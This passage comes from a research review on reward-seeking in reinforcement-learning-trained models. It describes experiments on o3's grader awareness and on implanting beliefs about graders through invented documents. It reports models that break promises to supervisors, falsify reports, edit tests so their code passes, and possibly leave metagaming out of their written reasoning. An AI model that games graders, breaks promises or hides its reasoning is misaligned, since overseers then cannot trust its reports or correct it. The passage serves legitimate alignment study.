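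These findings concern what the model reasons about and are weak evidence about its goals. Metagaming occurred alongside both aligned and misaligned actions, and in many alignment tests the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed at a similarly high level. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sign of the openly malicious character that some other experiments have produced. They also ran some of the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues used and found no misaligned behaviour, although the model had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this part of training.

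A model may think about a grader without wanting to please it. It could ignore the grader's preferences or act against them, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) tries to make the model's choice easier to interpret by using a very simple task. Experimenters can vary whether they call the task a test of reward hacking and whether they say the behaviour is unwanted. The paper cautions that the results may mostly reflect which interpretation of the task a given checkpoint tends to adopt.

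Later alignment training had mixed effects on o3. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. In the test where high scores blocked deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether o3 improved in the log test because its motives were better or because it had learned to leave metagaming out of its written reasoning.

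Evidence from inside a network can partly overcome this problem. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled RL episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic altered the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This is stronger evidence than finding the representation alone, because it shows that the network uses the representation. It still does not establish whether the model wants reward for its own sake.

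### Changing beliefs about the grader

A more direct test of reward-seeking is to change what a model believes the grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark and colleagues did this at four checkpoints of the same o3 run. They trained the model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preference as a fact. They did not state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test and act on what it thinks the tester wants.

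Changing only the belief about the grader would not be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style, it might assume that users like it too and adopt the style for their sake. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model with opposite conflicts. In one, the grader preferred style A and users preferred style B, and in the other the preferences were reversed. The measure was

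rate of style A when the grader prefers A − rate of style A when the grader prefers B.

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another in all six pairs. Each pair had three coding choices and two directions, so they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint.

The model's tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints, averaged over 14 coding tests. Its choices between the other authorities changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short programming problems and on a test involving a broken promise, but results were mixed on two of the other tests.

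The promise test also measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish the task. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty. In the other, they described the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards completion | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
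| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. The 87 per cent rate at the late checkpoint was close to the rate before any training on documents, so the model already usually broke its promise before that training. The larger effect was that it mostly kept its promise once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

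This result is the best available evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking before training has converged. The model's sensitivity to the grader was still changing between checkpoints, so its policy had not converged. The result contradicts a simple version of the inherited-character account, in which RL does not change the character's priorities, but it does not rule out a character that has learned to care about its grades.

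Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users. The method identified the right authority in most cases, but the model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of the four tests. They also studied two models Redwood Research had trained to cheat by editing the tests for their code. On one coding choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the increase suggests that they learned more than a narrow habit of editing tests. The difference between the models suggests that the starting model, or how strongly it absorbed the training, affects the result.

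The main o3 finding comes from one run, mostly with short programming tasks, and from copies that had not yet received safety training. Training on documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers considered other explanations for the trend, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none that adequately explained it.

Their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal. Redwood Research suggests an "honest test" to tell them apart, in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own weights and training inside an isolated environment. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept and set its reward to the maximum. One that wants influence later has a reason to decline, because developers might not deploy a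 model that accepted. But the model may not believe the offer, and if developers then train it on the result, it may learn to distrust such offers instead of changing its goals.
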